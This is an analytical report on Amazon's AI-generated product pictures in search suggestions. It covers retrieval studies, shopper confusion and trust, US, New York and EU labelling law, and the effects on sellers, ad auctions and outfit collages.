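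Amazon's catalogue has billions of products, so a good substitute should be even more likely there. But the participants were choosing substitutes for real items, which manufacturers tend to make in similar versions, whereas an image model can combine features that no manufacturer has combined. The participants also weren't spending their own money and didn't have to consider price or size.

The mixed ratings for Glance's app give an idea of what happens with invented products. Pradeep M and colleagues write that the scores were consistently above 3.5 out of 5, but only half of the scores were that high. Those scores are good enough for browsing, though some shoppers would be disappointed.

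### Would real photos serve better?

The main objection to Amazon's feature is that it could show photographs of real products instead. 9to5Google accepted that helping people get from an idea to a product is worthwhile, but argued that people come to Amazon "to buy actual, physical products". It would have preferred AI that looks through Amazon's millions of product images and shows those during a search. Android Central similarly wrote that AI suggestions would be fine if they worked like Visual Suggestions, where the AI interprets the query and then shows something real. It conceded that Amazon seems to intend the generated images only as a guide.

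GenIR offers some evidence against this view. When Gemma was given the top-ranked real image after each round, its searches improved quickly at first but levelled off after two to four rounds, and the question-and-answer method overtook it in longer searches. Yang and colleagues think the searches stopped improving because Gemma kept correcting small differences from one real image that was wrong in some larger way. A generated picture can change with every revision because it isn't limited to what is already in the collection.

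This is weak evidence about how a shop would work, because Gemma was shown one real image at a time, while a shop can show a whole row. Gemma also had to find one exact image, so a near miss counted as a failure. A shopper who sees a real couch close to the one they imagined may buy it, and Vlachou's results suggest that people often would. Vlachou also found that tests with a single right answer underrate systems that recommend clothes, because they ignore acceptable alternatives.

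The real images in GenIR also seem to have served only as feedback for rewriting the description. In a shop, the customer could tap a real photo to search for similar products, as "More like this" already allows. That would give real photos the same advantage that made GenIR's generated images successful. Choosing one picture out of four narrows the search by about as much whether the pictures are real or generated.

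Generated images have an advantage when the first search goes wrong. If Amazon fails to connect "woven side panels" with rattan, it will find photos of ordinary couches, and the shopper will have nothing useful to tap. An image model can still draw the panels. But it can do so only because it has learned what the phrase looks like, and an encoder trained on pictures and text can use the same kind of knowledge to find photographs directly. Yang and colleagues write that drawing the query adds no information to it. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested a model at Amazon that was already trained to match customers' search phrases with catalogue images.

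Amazon could also search with a generated picture without showing it to the shopper. Wu and colleagues' system does this, and its users see only real photographs. Most of GenIR's lead came from searching with the generated pictures, so a shop could probably get much of the benefit this way without the risk that customers mistake an invented product for a real one. This wouldn't satisfy critics who object to the energy use, because the shop would still have to generate the pictures.

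Showing generated pictures is worthwhile only if the customer's reaction to them improves the search. It might, because the pictures can be made to differ only in the feature that matters, such as the shape of a collar. Real photos also differ in colour, price, brand and the model wearing the shirt, so a customer may pass over the right collar because they dislike the colour. But a customer who sees a photo of a real shirt labelled "cowl neck" learns the term and can use it in any shop. On present evidence, real photos look like the better default, and generated ones seem most useful as a fallback when the real photos don't match what the customer wants.

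### Studies with people

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares shoppers who see generated pictures with shoppers who see real photos in the same place. Research on AI shopping tools often relies on small groups and questionnaires. *FashionM3* (2025), for instance, reports a one-hour study in which 12 people tried an AI fashion assistant and then answered ten questions. One participant praised how easy it was to communicate "through text, images, and dialogue", but a satisfaction survey can't show whether people found better clothes.

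The most informative study is older and concerns designers looking for ideas. In *GenQuery*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked 16 designers to collect ideas for two posters, one with a search tool similar to Pinterest and the other with a version that included generative AI. Each task lasted 20 minutes. The AI version let designers change part of a picture and search with the result, and it used a language model to suggest more specific wording for vague queries.

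With the AI features, the designers made 71% fewer text searches, 3.7 on average instead of 12.8. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the results 0.94 points higher and their ability to express what they wanted accurately 1.69 points higher. Around 36% of the designs they saved came from searches with generated pictures. These results support Amazon's view that people can use a picture to express what they struggle to put into words, although the suggested wording probably accounts for some of the drop in text searches.

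However, they saved fewer designs on average with the AI features (9.8) than without them (12.4). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 16 people the study could easily have missed a real one.

Some designers got so absorbed in fixing the generated pictures that they neglected the search. One kept generating new pictures because a hiker had no legs. Another explained that bad results in an ordinary search are easy to ignore because there is nothing to fix. The distraction mostly affected people with a specific picture in mind, while those with only a rough idea were happier to search with whatever the AI produced.

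That could be a problem for Amazon, whose example is a customer who knows exactly which collar they want. Such a customer might keep adding words to correct a sleeve or a button when the right shirt is already one tap away. Amazon's customers have less opportunity to get stuck than the designers had, because they can't edit the pictures directly. A strange picture can also be useful to a designer collecting ideas, but it would be no help to someone who wants to buy a shirt.

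## Are shoppers misled by pictures of products that do not exist?

A generated picture could improve a search and still mislead the person who taps it. Critics in June 2026 tended to conflate three complaints. The first is confusion, where shoppers think the pictured product is for sale. The second is disappointment, where shoppers know the product is invented but expect to find one just like it. The third is distrust, where shoppers who have seen invented products stop believing the pictures in real listings. A good label can prevent most confusion, but it does little to prevent disappointment and could either reduce or increase distrust.

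### Do people think the product is for sale?

PPC Land (2026) made the strongest case that shoppers may be confused, writing on 4 June that Amazon's labelling did not make the pictures' origin "unmistakable to a casual user mid-search". The worry is reasonable, because people who are typing pay little attention to what surrounds the search bar, and the pictures are small and change with each word. Nearly every other product picture in a shop shows something the shop sells, so shoppers will tend to assume that these do too.

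The details are easy to get wrong. Thurrott's early report, *Amazon Search Will Now Generate AI Images of Products*, said the app would show the invented products "in its search results", but they appear earlier, among the suggestions under the search bar. A shopper who saw an invented shirt in the results, surrounded by prices and star ratings, would have good reason to think it was for sale, but less reason if it appeared without a price in a list of suggestions.

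Amazon's public relations team answered the criticism on 5 June. It told Android Central that the pictures represent the words typed, that the label "AI image" appears beneath the search bar, and that a line invites customers to find products that look like the AI images. 9to5Google had quoted that line on launch day, so Amazon did not add it in response to the complaints. It's less clear whether the "AI image" label was there from the start, because the text of Amazon's announcement doesn't mention one. Android Authority later updated its launch article to emphasise the labels. PPC Land published its verdict the day before Amazon's reply and didn't explain which labels it had looked at.

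The label "AI image" is also ambiguous, because customers can't tell from it whether the product exists. Many Amazon sellers use AI to make pictures of real products, sometimes with Amazon's own tools (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon is requiring sellers to label AI-generated people in product images*). The collages in Shop by style are also AI-generated, and customers can buy the products they show. A customer could therefore reasonably take "AI image" to mean an AI-made picture of a real shirt. The longer line is better because it distinguishes the products from the AI images, but customers still have to infer that the pictured product isn't real, so "Not a real product" would be plainer.

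A customer who mistakes an AI-generated shirt for a real product will probably find out before paying, because the shirt isn't among the listings that appear after they tap its picture. Usually the result is a wasted search and some annoyance, but a hasty customer might buy the top result, thinking it is the shirt they tapped, and receive one that matches its listing but not the picture.

There don't appear to be any published accounts from customers who mistook a generated picture for a real product. Android Authority asked its readers to try the feature and polled them about it, but 33 votes from readers of an Android news site can't show how ordinary shoppers react. On 1 August, Foley (2026), in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images*, grouped Amazon with other platforms that had annoyed people with AI pictures. The complaint in the article's summary is that companies generate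 or edit photos without users' consent, which is a different problem from misleading shoppers.

### Wanting something that nobody sells

9to5Google predicted trouble for customers who "suddenly cannot find a product that matches what Amazon just showed them". Android Authority wondered what would happen if someone loved a preview but was disappointed by the real clothes. PPC Land gave the example of a generated image of a terracotta linen sofa with angular legs, which leads to a page of sofas that only roughly resemble it. PPC Land argued that more AI could not fix this mismatch, because the shopper's expectation came from a made-up object.

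Amazon's reply doesn't address this complaint. The labels may make clear that this exact sofa isn't for sale, but inviting customers to find products that look like it implies that such products exist. They probably do for a plain round blue rug, but they may not for an unusual combination of features. Customers with unusual requests most need help describing what they want, and they are also the most likely to be disappointed.

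A picture can also make people fussier. A customer who types "round blue and cream rug" would probably accept many different rugs. Once they have tapped a picture of one with a blue medallion, they have a particular rug in mind, and a perfectly good one without the medallion seems second-best. A photograph of a real dress that has sold out can have the same effect, but the dress exists, so the customer can look for it second-hand or wait for more stock.

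PPC Land probably goes too far in ruling out a technical fix. Before showing a picture, Amazon could search its catalogue for similar products and drop the picture if even the best match was poor, so that customers would see only pictures that lead to similar products. This would take an extra search for each picture, although Amazon could save the result with any picture it reuses. Amazon hasn't said whether it runs such a check.

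Disappointment mostly wastes customers' time, but it also loses Amazon sales, because a shopper who dislikes the results may decide that Amazon has nothing suitable and leave. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to make its pictures resemble the products it sells. It has less incentive to prevent confusion, because a confused customer may still tap and buy something.

### Do invented pictures weaken trust in real ones?

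The launch coverage touched on this question only briefly. Android Central wrote that "authenticity is the issue", and PPC Land objected that Amazon was putting "objects that look like products but are not products" into a search system built to lead people to real stock. A stronger version of the argument is that online shoppers rely on pictures to judge colour, texture and size because they can't handle the goods. If the shop itself shows them pictures of things that don't exist, they have less reason to trust any picture.

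Shoppers seem to dislike AI-made pictures in listings. *AI-Generated Product Photos Are Putting Off Online Shoppers, Study Finds* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports a Baymard survey in which a majority of US shoppers were less confident about buying a product if its photos appeared to be AI-generated. The survey covers what people think they would do, and they may react differently when they are actually shopping. Its findings also apply only to pictures that shoppers recognise as AI-made, not to those they take for photographs.

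The survey is also about pictures in listings, where shoppers who suspect a picture is AI-generated have good reason to worry that the real colour or fabric will differ. Pictures under the search bar could still make people more suspicious of listings, but the survey doesn't test that. If trust in Amazon's pictures does fall, AI pictures in listings are a more likely cause than those under the search bar.

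Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, argued that a compulsory AI label on pictures of people "invites shoppers to distrust an otherwise lawful image". That distrust is bad for a seller whose picture shows the product accurately, but some distrust is useful in Amazon's search bar, where customers shouldn't rely on the picture as a guide to what will arrive.

Labelling some AI pictures may also lead people to assume that the unlabelled ones are photographs. In July, Amazon told sellers to tag listing images that contain photorealistic AI-generated people, and said it would mark those listings for shoppers. As Tolomia describes it, the rule doesn't apply to an AI-generated picture of just a rug. A customer could see "AI image" under the search bar, tap a rug, and then mistake an unlabelled AI-generated picture in the results for a photograph. Nobody seems to have checked how often this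 happens on Amazon.

Amazon could measure confusion quickly and at little cost. It could show some customers the current label and others a plainer one, then ask those who tap a picture whether they think the item in it is for sale. Suppose 15% get this wrong with the current label and 10% with the plainer one. With about 690 answers per group, Amazon would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

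The number of taps, the usual measure for a search feature, would not show whether shoppers are misled, because a customer who believes that a pictured shirt is for sale has more reason to tap it. A clearer label might reduce taps while serving customers better. To study trust, Amazon could withhold the feature from a random group for a few months and compare how often each group buys from ordinary listings. Amazon would also need to ask people about their trust, because better searches would affect sales too.

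### Deception under US law

Four legal rules matter most here, two in the United States and two in the European Union, and they treat an invented rug quite differently from an invented person.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Picture of an invented rug | Invented shirt on an invented person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal ban on deceptive practices | In force | Covered if it misleads reasonable shoppers | Covered if it misleads reasonable shoppers |
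| New York's synthetic performer law | In force since 9 June | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| EU duty to mark AI output for machines | In force since 2 August | Covered if the feature reaches the EU | Covered if the feature reaches the EU |
| EU duty to label "deep fakes" visibly | In force since 2 August | Arguably covered if the feature reaches the EU | Arguably covered if the feature reaches the EU |

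No federal law requires companies to disclose that they used AI in advertising, as Tolomia notes, but the general ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act still applies. So do state consumer protection laws, according to *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a guide for advertisers by the law firm Croke Fairchild.

To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company's claim, omission or other practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it can act even if a practice misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

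A product picture in a shopping app can falsely imply that Amazon sells the item, even though Amazon never says so. The FTC considers the overall impression, including the labels, the position of the picture and the lack of a price. Amazon has a fairly good defence on this point, because a reasonable person who reads the line about finding products that look like the AI images would probably understand that the pictures don't show actual products.

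It is less clear whether shoppers read Amazon's labels. According to Croke Fairchild's summary, the FTC expects a clear disclosure to be close to the content it explains, prominent enough for people to notice and understand, and not hidden in fine print or behind a link. Amazon's labels appear to be close enough to the pictures, but if a survey found that many users missed them or misunderstood "AI image", Amazon's defence would be much weaker.

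A false impression can be material even if it doesn't change what someone finally buys. Believing that a shirt is for sale, for example, affects whether a shopper taps its picture. Amazon could also argue that any mistake is immaterial because customers choose what to buy from real listings, but the FTC's position is that a company can break the law by using deception to get a customer's attention, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. Amazon therefore can't rely on the results page alone to correct a false impression.

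Disappointed customers would have a weaker claim, because Amazon promises only products that look like the picture, and similarity is a matter of degree. A few poor matches wouldn't make that promise deceptive, but it might be deceptive if the results regularly looked nothing like the pictures.

The feature also somewhat resembles bait advertising. In the classic case, a shop advertises a cheap sewing machine that it doesn't want to sell, then steers customers towards a more expensive one. The FTC's guides describe this as an insincere offer meant to switch customers to something else. Amazon also shows customers a product that it won't sell them, then presents others.

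However, the shop's trick works because customers believe the offer. Amazon's picture has no price or purchase button, and the app tells customers that tapping it will bring up other products. If customers reasonably took the picture for an offer, the comparison would be much closer, since the FTC's guides cover misleading illustrations as well as words. The bait argument therefore adds little to the claim that the pictures confuse customers. The guides aren't binding on their own, so the FTC would still have to prove deception under Section 5.

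According to Tolomia, California moved this year to require major AI developers to put watermarks in any images their systems produce. This could apply to a picture of a rug as well as a picture of a person. But a watermark that only software can read would not help a customer looking at the search bar.

### Invented people in New York

New York's synthetic performer law took effect six days after Amazon launched the feature. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" it actually knows is in the advertisement. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure intended to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real individual.

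The law doesn't cover the invented products. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* describes AI-generated products, backgrounds and scenery as outside the law's scope, and Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) also describes the law as limited to human likenesses. It matters here only if Amazon's generated images of clothes include people, and Amazon hasn't said whether they do. An image model trained on fashion photographs will often draw someone wearing the clothes unless its developers prevent it.

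Suppose a customer types "shirt with a draped collar" and sees one on an invented woman. Several points would be open to argument:

- **Whether the picture is an advertisement.** The law applies to advertisements for goods the business deals in. Nobody deals in the invented shirt, but Amazon shows it to lead customers to shirts that it does sell.
- **Whether the woman is a performer.** Croke Fairchild lists AI-generated models in product photography among the likeliest cases. If the picture shows only a torso or a hand, the answer is uncertain.
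- **Whether Amazon knows.** Amazon knows that its system generates pictures, but no employee may have seen this one. The law doesn't explain how to decide what a company knows.
- **Whether "AI image" is enough.** The business has to disclose the performer, and the label mentions only the image. Croke Fairchild suggests wording such as "AI-generated performer", but warns that no wording is certain to satisfy the law until a court or the state gives guidance.

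The law exempts media, such as newspapers and streaming services, that merely publish other companies' advertisements. The exemption probably wouldn't help Amazon, because according to Croke Fairchild it doesn't protect a platform that also creates the advertisement.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If every picture counted separately, a thousand pictures would cost almost $5 million. Amazon may generate far more than a thousand pictures in a day, so a court would probably look for another way to count. Amazon could avoid the question by generating images of clothes without people in them.

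New York's law is partly about actors' jobs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was its biggest supporter, according to Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*. The American Association of Advertising Agencies opposed it, complaining of "compliance uncertainty". Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted by the trade site Net Influencer, doubted that people are harmed simply because someone in an advertisement looks real and isn't. His doubt applies well to Amazon's pictures, since a shopper looking for a shirt with a certain collar has little reason to care whether the woman wearing it exists. The shopper has much more reason to care whether the shirt exists, but the law requires disclosure only of the woman.

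In July, Hawaii enacted a law nearly identical to New York's. California's legislature passed its own bill at the end of August and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. ArentFox Schiff described a version of the California bill that covered only advertisements "prominently" featuring a synthetic performer, but did not require actual knowledge and could have let private parties sue.

Consumers can't sue under New York's law and have to complain to the Attorney General instead. Net Influencer reported that her office was receiving complaints by September, but didn't identify the companies involved. Neither that report nor the law firms' guides mentions any action by a regulator or court over Amazon's search pictures. This is weak evidence that there has been none, since most of these sources are about New York's law and the latest is from September.

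### If the feature reached Europe

If Amazon brought the generated images to the European Union, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would apply. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, although a law that took effect in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, as the law firm Cobalt explains.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer decides how to use the system. One company can be both, and Amazon probably would be if it built the image generator itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

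As a provider, Amazon would have to mark every generated picture so that software could detect its origin, whether or not the picture misleads anyone. According to Cobalt, the extension for systems already on the market before August ended on 2 December 2026. Amazon might also have to tell customers that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The Commission gives the example of a system that generates images while interacting directly with a person, which fairly describes the search bar.

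As a deployer, Amazon would have to label any "deep fakes" visibly. The Act defines that term more broadly than most people, who wouldn't use it for a picture of a rug. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* breaks the definition into four parts: the content must resemble something; that thing must be "existing"; it must be a person, object, place, entity or event; and the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful.

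A picture of an invented rug meets the first three conditions fairly easily. The Commission counts consumer goods as objects, and it counts something as "existing" if it could plausibly exist. That rules out a dragon but includes a round blue rug that nobody makes. Amazon therefore couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that the product isn't real.

The dispute would be over whether the picture falsely appears authentic. In the Commission's closest example, an advertiser uses AI to make a product look better than it is. Amazon's picture doesn't show an actual product, so it doesn't make any particular one look better. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that content may fall outside the definition if the audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. Amazon could argue that shoppers don't expect search suggestions to be authentic, just as they don't expect a drawing of a sofa on a website's menu to show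 a particular sofa.

The Commission also wants companies to consider viewers who are easier to mislead, such as children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. If such people are a foreseeable part of the audience, a picture can count as a deep fake even if it would fool only them. Amazon's customers include many such people, and the generated pictures are meant to look like realistic products, so Amazon would be wise to assume that the duty applies.

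It would then need a clear label that people see no later than the picture. A voluntary EU code of practice calls for a label containing the letters "AI", placed in the picture where practicable and visible against any background. Amazon's "AI image" label contains those letters, but it may fall short of the code if it appears only once beneath the search bar and not on each picture. The Act allows less intrusive labels for evidently artistic or fictional works, but not for purely commercial content.

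Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. For Amazon, 3% of turnover would be far more than €15 million. National authorities will enforce the rules and may interpret them differently, so the same picture of a rug might need a more prominent label in one country than in another.

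## What changes for sellers and advertisers

Sellers try to get noticed on Amazon largely by writing listings that contain the terms shoppers type and by bidding on those terms to advertise. Tapping a generated picture starts a search based at least partly on how products look, which could help some sellers and hurt others.

### How shoppers normally find a product

When someone types "round rug", Amazon finds matching listings and ranks them. AMALYTIX, which makes software for Amazon sellers, reports that Amazon's help pages list price, availability, selection and sales history among the ranking factors. Products with more sales generally appear higher.

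This makes it hard to launch a product. A new rug has no sales, so it ranks low and few people see it. In a defence of its advertising business, Amazon wrote that its early search favoured products with many reviews, clicks and purchases, which hid newer and sometimes more helpful ones. Amazon presents advertising as a remedy, since the seller of a new rug can pay for a prominent place.

The usual way to do this is a Sponsored Products ad, which promotes a single listing and costs the seller money only when someone clicks. Sellers can choose keywords to bid on. In a simple example from Amazon Ads' *The author's guide to Sponsored Products*, one author bids $0.75 on "war novels", another bids $0.60, and the higher bid wins.

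In the real auction, Amazon scores each ad on both its bid and its relevance to the shopper. Hundreds of thousands of ads may compete for one search. Amazon says about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and the average winner's bid was about the 128th highest. Advertising brought Amazon $68.6 billion in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026), though this includes video ads and ads on other websites.

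### What a tap changes

When a shopper taps an AI-generated image of a cowl-neck shirt, the results can include shirts whose collars look right in the photograph even if the seller never wrote "cowl neck", and may leave out shirts with all the right words but a different collar. EcomCrew's *Amazon Adds AI-Generated Product Images to Search, Raising Questions About Consumer Trust* (2026), an article on a site that teaches people to sell online, predicts that a product unlike the tapped picture "may lose that click entirely", however good its listing is. EcomCrew offers no data for this prediction. It also wrote that Amazon had no immediate plans to add categories, although Amazon had promised more.

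How much a product's appearance matters depends on how Amazon sorts the products that look most like the picture. If it sorts 1,000 similar rugs by past sales, the best-sellers still come first, but if it sorts them by resemblance, a rug from an unknown seller could rank above them all. Amazon hasn't said how it orders these results, so it's unclear whether the feature helps new sellers.

Even a high position may not help the seller who earned it, because several merchants often sell the same product through one shared listing. Amazon (2026) told EU regulators in a compliance report that it chooses which merchant's offer to feature based on factors such as price, including shipping, and estimated delivery speed. If the US shop works similarly, a seller who pays for better photographs of a rug could help a rival who sells the same rug for less.

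Sellers can still adapt by clearly photographing details such as a collar or pattern. They may also be tempted to replace photographs with AI-generated images, because some older search models ranked these above equally relevant real ones.

### Advertisements in the results

Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether the results after a tap include ads, or how it would choose those ads. Its June announcement doesn't mention advertising. Amazon's guide to advertising in its AI shopping tools, published eight days later, covers Alexa for Shopping but not the generated images or Shop by style.

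PPC Land pointed out that the pictures appear before the keyword search that triggers most ads. If more shoppers tap pictures instead of finishing their queries, keyword bids will be less directly connected to what shoppers do. But Amazon still has the words they typed, and it could run an ordinary auction on those. It can also place ads without keywords. According to Amazon Ads, Sponsored Products can reach people who are "viewing similar products", and Amazon could treat the tapped picture as one of those products.

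The picture could also change which ad wins. Amazon hasn't published its formula, but in a simplified version, it multiplies each seller's bid by the chance that the shopper will click. Suppose two sellers bid on "round rug", and the shopper taps a picture with a blue medallion, which only rug B has. The shopper may then be more likely to click on rug B, which could let its ad win.

| | Bid | Chance of a click before the tap | Score before | Chance of a click after the tap | Score after |
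|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug A | $1.00 | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1% | 1.0 cent |
| Rug B | $0.60 | 2% | 1.2 cents | 4% | 2.4 cents |

After the tap, rug B wins instead of rug A, although neither seller has changed a bid. A seller whose product looks right could therefore pay less to advertise.

The saving depends on how Amazon sets the price of a click. Rug B's seller bids $0.60 but needs just over $0.25 to beat rug A, and would pay only that in a traditional second-price auction. Amazon now also sets a "soft reserve", its estimate of what the place is worth. If the soft reserve is $0.40, the seller pays $0.40, but if it is $0.70, the seller pays the full bid.

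The FTC and 22 states sued Amazon on 31 August 2026, alleging that it let advertisers believe they were in second-price auctions while charging Sponsored Products advertisers their full bid about 80% of the time in 2024. Amazon says it describes its pricing properly and never charges more than the bid. The case gives sellers a reason to want clear rules before Amazon uses generated pictures to choose ads, though the case itself isn't about those pictures.

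Ads in these results seem likely, if they aren't there already. Google put shopping ads in Google Lens in October 2024, as PPC Land reported. Amazon has also put ads in its shopping assistant. In March 2026, after a trial period, it began charging for sponsored prompts, which invite shoppers to ask the assistant about a product.

Sellers would then need to know which pictures led to sales. Amazon Ads advises them to study a report of the search terms that worked and to bid more competitively on the best ones. If that report showed only "round blue and cream rug", the seller of rug B couldn't tell from it that the medallion had led to the sale.

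### Shop by style

Customers can buy the items in a Shop by style collage, so it can lead directly to a sale. Press accounts differ on what a collage contains. Thurrott described products meant to be worn together, while Android Central described silk shirts sorted into styles, such as business or party. Amazon recommends the collages to people "looking for outfit inspiration", which fits Thurrott's account better. An example in TechYes' *Amazon search bar ai images* (2026) also fits it better, as a search for denim shorts brings up a row of suggested outfits.

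If the collages show outfits, sellers could benefit from searches they would never have bid on. Someone who types "women's silk shirt" might see a pair of shoes and buy those too. PYMNTS's *Amazon Adds AI Image Search to Its Shopping App* calls this an "outfit-first entry point into the catalog".

Amazon hasn't explained how it assigns themes such as "Urban luxe". It could have a language model suggest themes and then find products whose embeddings are close to each one. It could also group similar products first and have the model name the groups, which would ensure that each theme had enough products. Either way, sellers have little information to act on, because knowing that a shirt is silk doesn't tell them whether Amazon's software will label it "Urban luxe".

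Assembling an outfit requires a different kind of matching from visual search, because the product most similar to a silk shirt is another silk shirt. Outfit systems typically learn from outfits that people have put together. The model learns to give a high compatibility score to items that people combine and a low score to random combinations. A simple way to score a whole outfit is to average the scores of all its pairs:

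S = (sum of c(i, j) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Here c(i, j) is the compatibility of items i and j. Suppose a shirt scores 0.9 with black trousers and 0.8 with a pair of boots, but the trousers and boots score only 0.4 together. The outfit scores 0.7. Replacing the black trousers with grey ones that score 0.8 with both the shirt and the boots raises the outfit's score to 0.8, even though the grey trousers match the shirt less well.

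With 1,000 pairs of trousers and 1,000 pairs of shoes, there are a million possible outfits for one shirt. A system can save time by adding one item at a time, but if it always takes the best next item, it will choose the black trousers. Keeping several promising combinations at each step makes this less likely. Glance's app instead starts from a generated picture of the whole outfit. Amazon hasn't said which approach it uses.

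It also hasn't disclosed whether payment affects which products appear, as PPC Land noted. This matters more than for an ordinary ad, because shoppers may take a collage for style advice. A collage also has room for only a few products. In research cited by PPC Land, Workflow Labs found that Amazon's former assistant, Rufus, cut the number of products a shopper considered from roughly 50 to five. If collages narrow the choice as much, sellers left out of them could lose many customers without knowing why.

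### Is an invented picture fairer to sellers?

An AI-generated rug belongs to no seller, so showing it gives no one free publicity. If Amazon showed a photograph of a real rug under the search bar, that rug's seller would get a place above every search result. Choosing the rug by past sales would strengthen the best-sellers, and auctioning the place would turn a search suggestion into an ad. Amazon also sells products under its own brands, so rivals would watch closely for favouritism, although Amazon denies in its EU report that it favours its own products.

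This is a reasonable argument for invented pictures, but Amazon doesn't seem to have made it, and Amazon could be fair in other ways, such as rotating photographs from different sellers. Invented pictures also aren't entirely neutral. Image models tend to fill gaps with common features, so a seller of conventional rugs will probably benefit more often than a seller of unusual ones. A shopper who wants something unusual can correct this by adding words to the search, but only if they think of it.

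The main drawback for sellers is that Amazon's model now creates the first picture many shoppers see. A seller may have spent a lot on photography, but shoppers will compare the result with an idealised rug that nobody has to manufacture at a profit. Sellers care about who controls pictures. After feedback from them, Amazon said in *Update to how product detail page images are selected* that it would prioritise brand owners' images on product pages and use other sellers' images only when required ones were missing. But sellers never controlled the search bar, so the first impression they are losing there was only partly theirs.

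No named seller or brand appears to have commented publicly on the generated pictures. Most of the arguments on sellers' behalf come from trade publications, and many sellers may not have noticed any difference.

### Could the pictures encourage copying?

An image model can produce an image close to a design in its training data. If Amazon's model generated a chair much like a famous designer's, tapping the image might bring up cheap imitations as well as the original.

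In the United States, a design patent can protect a product's look. Making or selling a chair can infringe the patent if an ordinary buyer would find it substantially the same as the protected design. Amazon doesn't sell the chair in the generated picture, so the picture alone probably doesn't infringe, but selling an imitation might. Copyright generally doesn't protect the cut of a dress, but it can protect a fabric print, and a generated picture could reproduce a print closely enough to infringe copyright even if nobody sells the dress.

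Visual search can already lead shoppers to copies of a design, and the AI-generated pictures probably add only a little to that problem. PPC Land describes a shopper who points Lens Live at a jacket in a boutique and adds a cheaper alternative to an Amazon cart. Because that search starts from the actual design, it is more likely to find close copies than a search that starts from an AI-generated approximation. Amazon could reduce the added risk by checking generated pictures against known protected designs, but it hasn't said whether it does.

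### Selling designs before anyone makes them

A manufacturer could also base a new product on a generated picture. If thousands of people tap pictures of round rugs with blue medallions and then leave without buying, there may be a market for such a rug. Amazon did not mention this use in its announcement or its reply to critics.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already lets merchants sell AI-designed clothes that don't exist yet. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A merchant types a description such as "dress, v-neck, slim-fit, long sleeves", and an image model produces several photorealistic pictures of the garment on an invented person. The merchant picks the best ones or changes the description and tries again. Shoppers can then order the garment. If enough do, the merchant has it made; otherwise, the merchant can refund them.

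The researchers adjusted the image model, a version of Stable Diffusion, to suit each merchant's taste. Their training method compares each picture a merchant picked with all the ones the merchant rejected at the same time:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(rₙ − rₚ))

Here rₚ is the model's score for the picked picture, rₙ is its score for a rejected one, and the sum covers all the rejected ones. P is the probability that the picked picture beats them all. If the picked picture scores 2 and three rejected ones score 1, 1 and 0, P is about 53%. Training raises P. The model also receives information about the merchant, such as product style and price level. When two shops entered the same description of a dress, one got a minimalist design with bell sleeves and the other got one with sequins.

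Within the same shops, shoppers clicked on AI-designed items 17.81% more often than on human-designed ones in search results, and 13.35% more often in recommendations. The conversion rate, or how often shoppers buy, was 17.27% higher. If that rate counts purchases per click, the two gains together mean about 38% more orders per appearance in search.

These large differences don't come from a randomised test. Merchants chose which designs to sell, and they may have used AI for the trendiest ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI-designed items did better because they had more attractive pictures and could be launched in days instead of months. Their own panel's ratings cast some doubt on the first explanation. Eight fashion experts, who didn't know which pictures were AI-generated, gave the AI-generated ones an average of 1.67 out of 2 and pictures of human-designed items 1.77. The AI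 designs did worst on craftsmanship, at 1.45 against 1.76. Speed may matter more, although many small shops probably have worse photographs than the ones the experts saw.

Clicks and orders also don't show whether buyers liked what arrived, or how many waited for a garment the merchant decided not to make. Lin and colleagues write that merchants can cover the cost of refunds with their best-selling designs. This helps merchants, but a refund doesn't help a buyer who needed the dress for a wedding.

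Amazon would find it harder to work this way. Alibaba's merchants choose designs they believe they can have made, then count paid orders. Amazon's pictures come from shoppers' descriptions and may be impractical to manufacture. They also vary from one search to the next, so Amazon would first have to group similar ones. It would then have only taps to count, and people tap many things they wouldn't buy.
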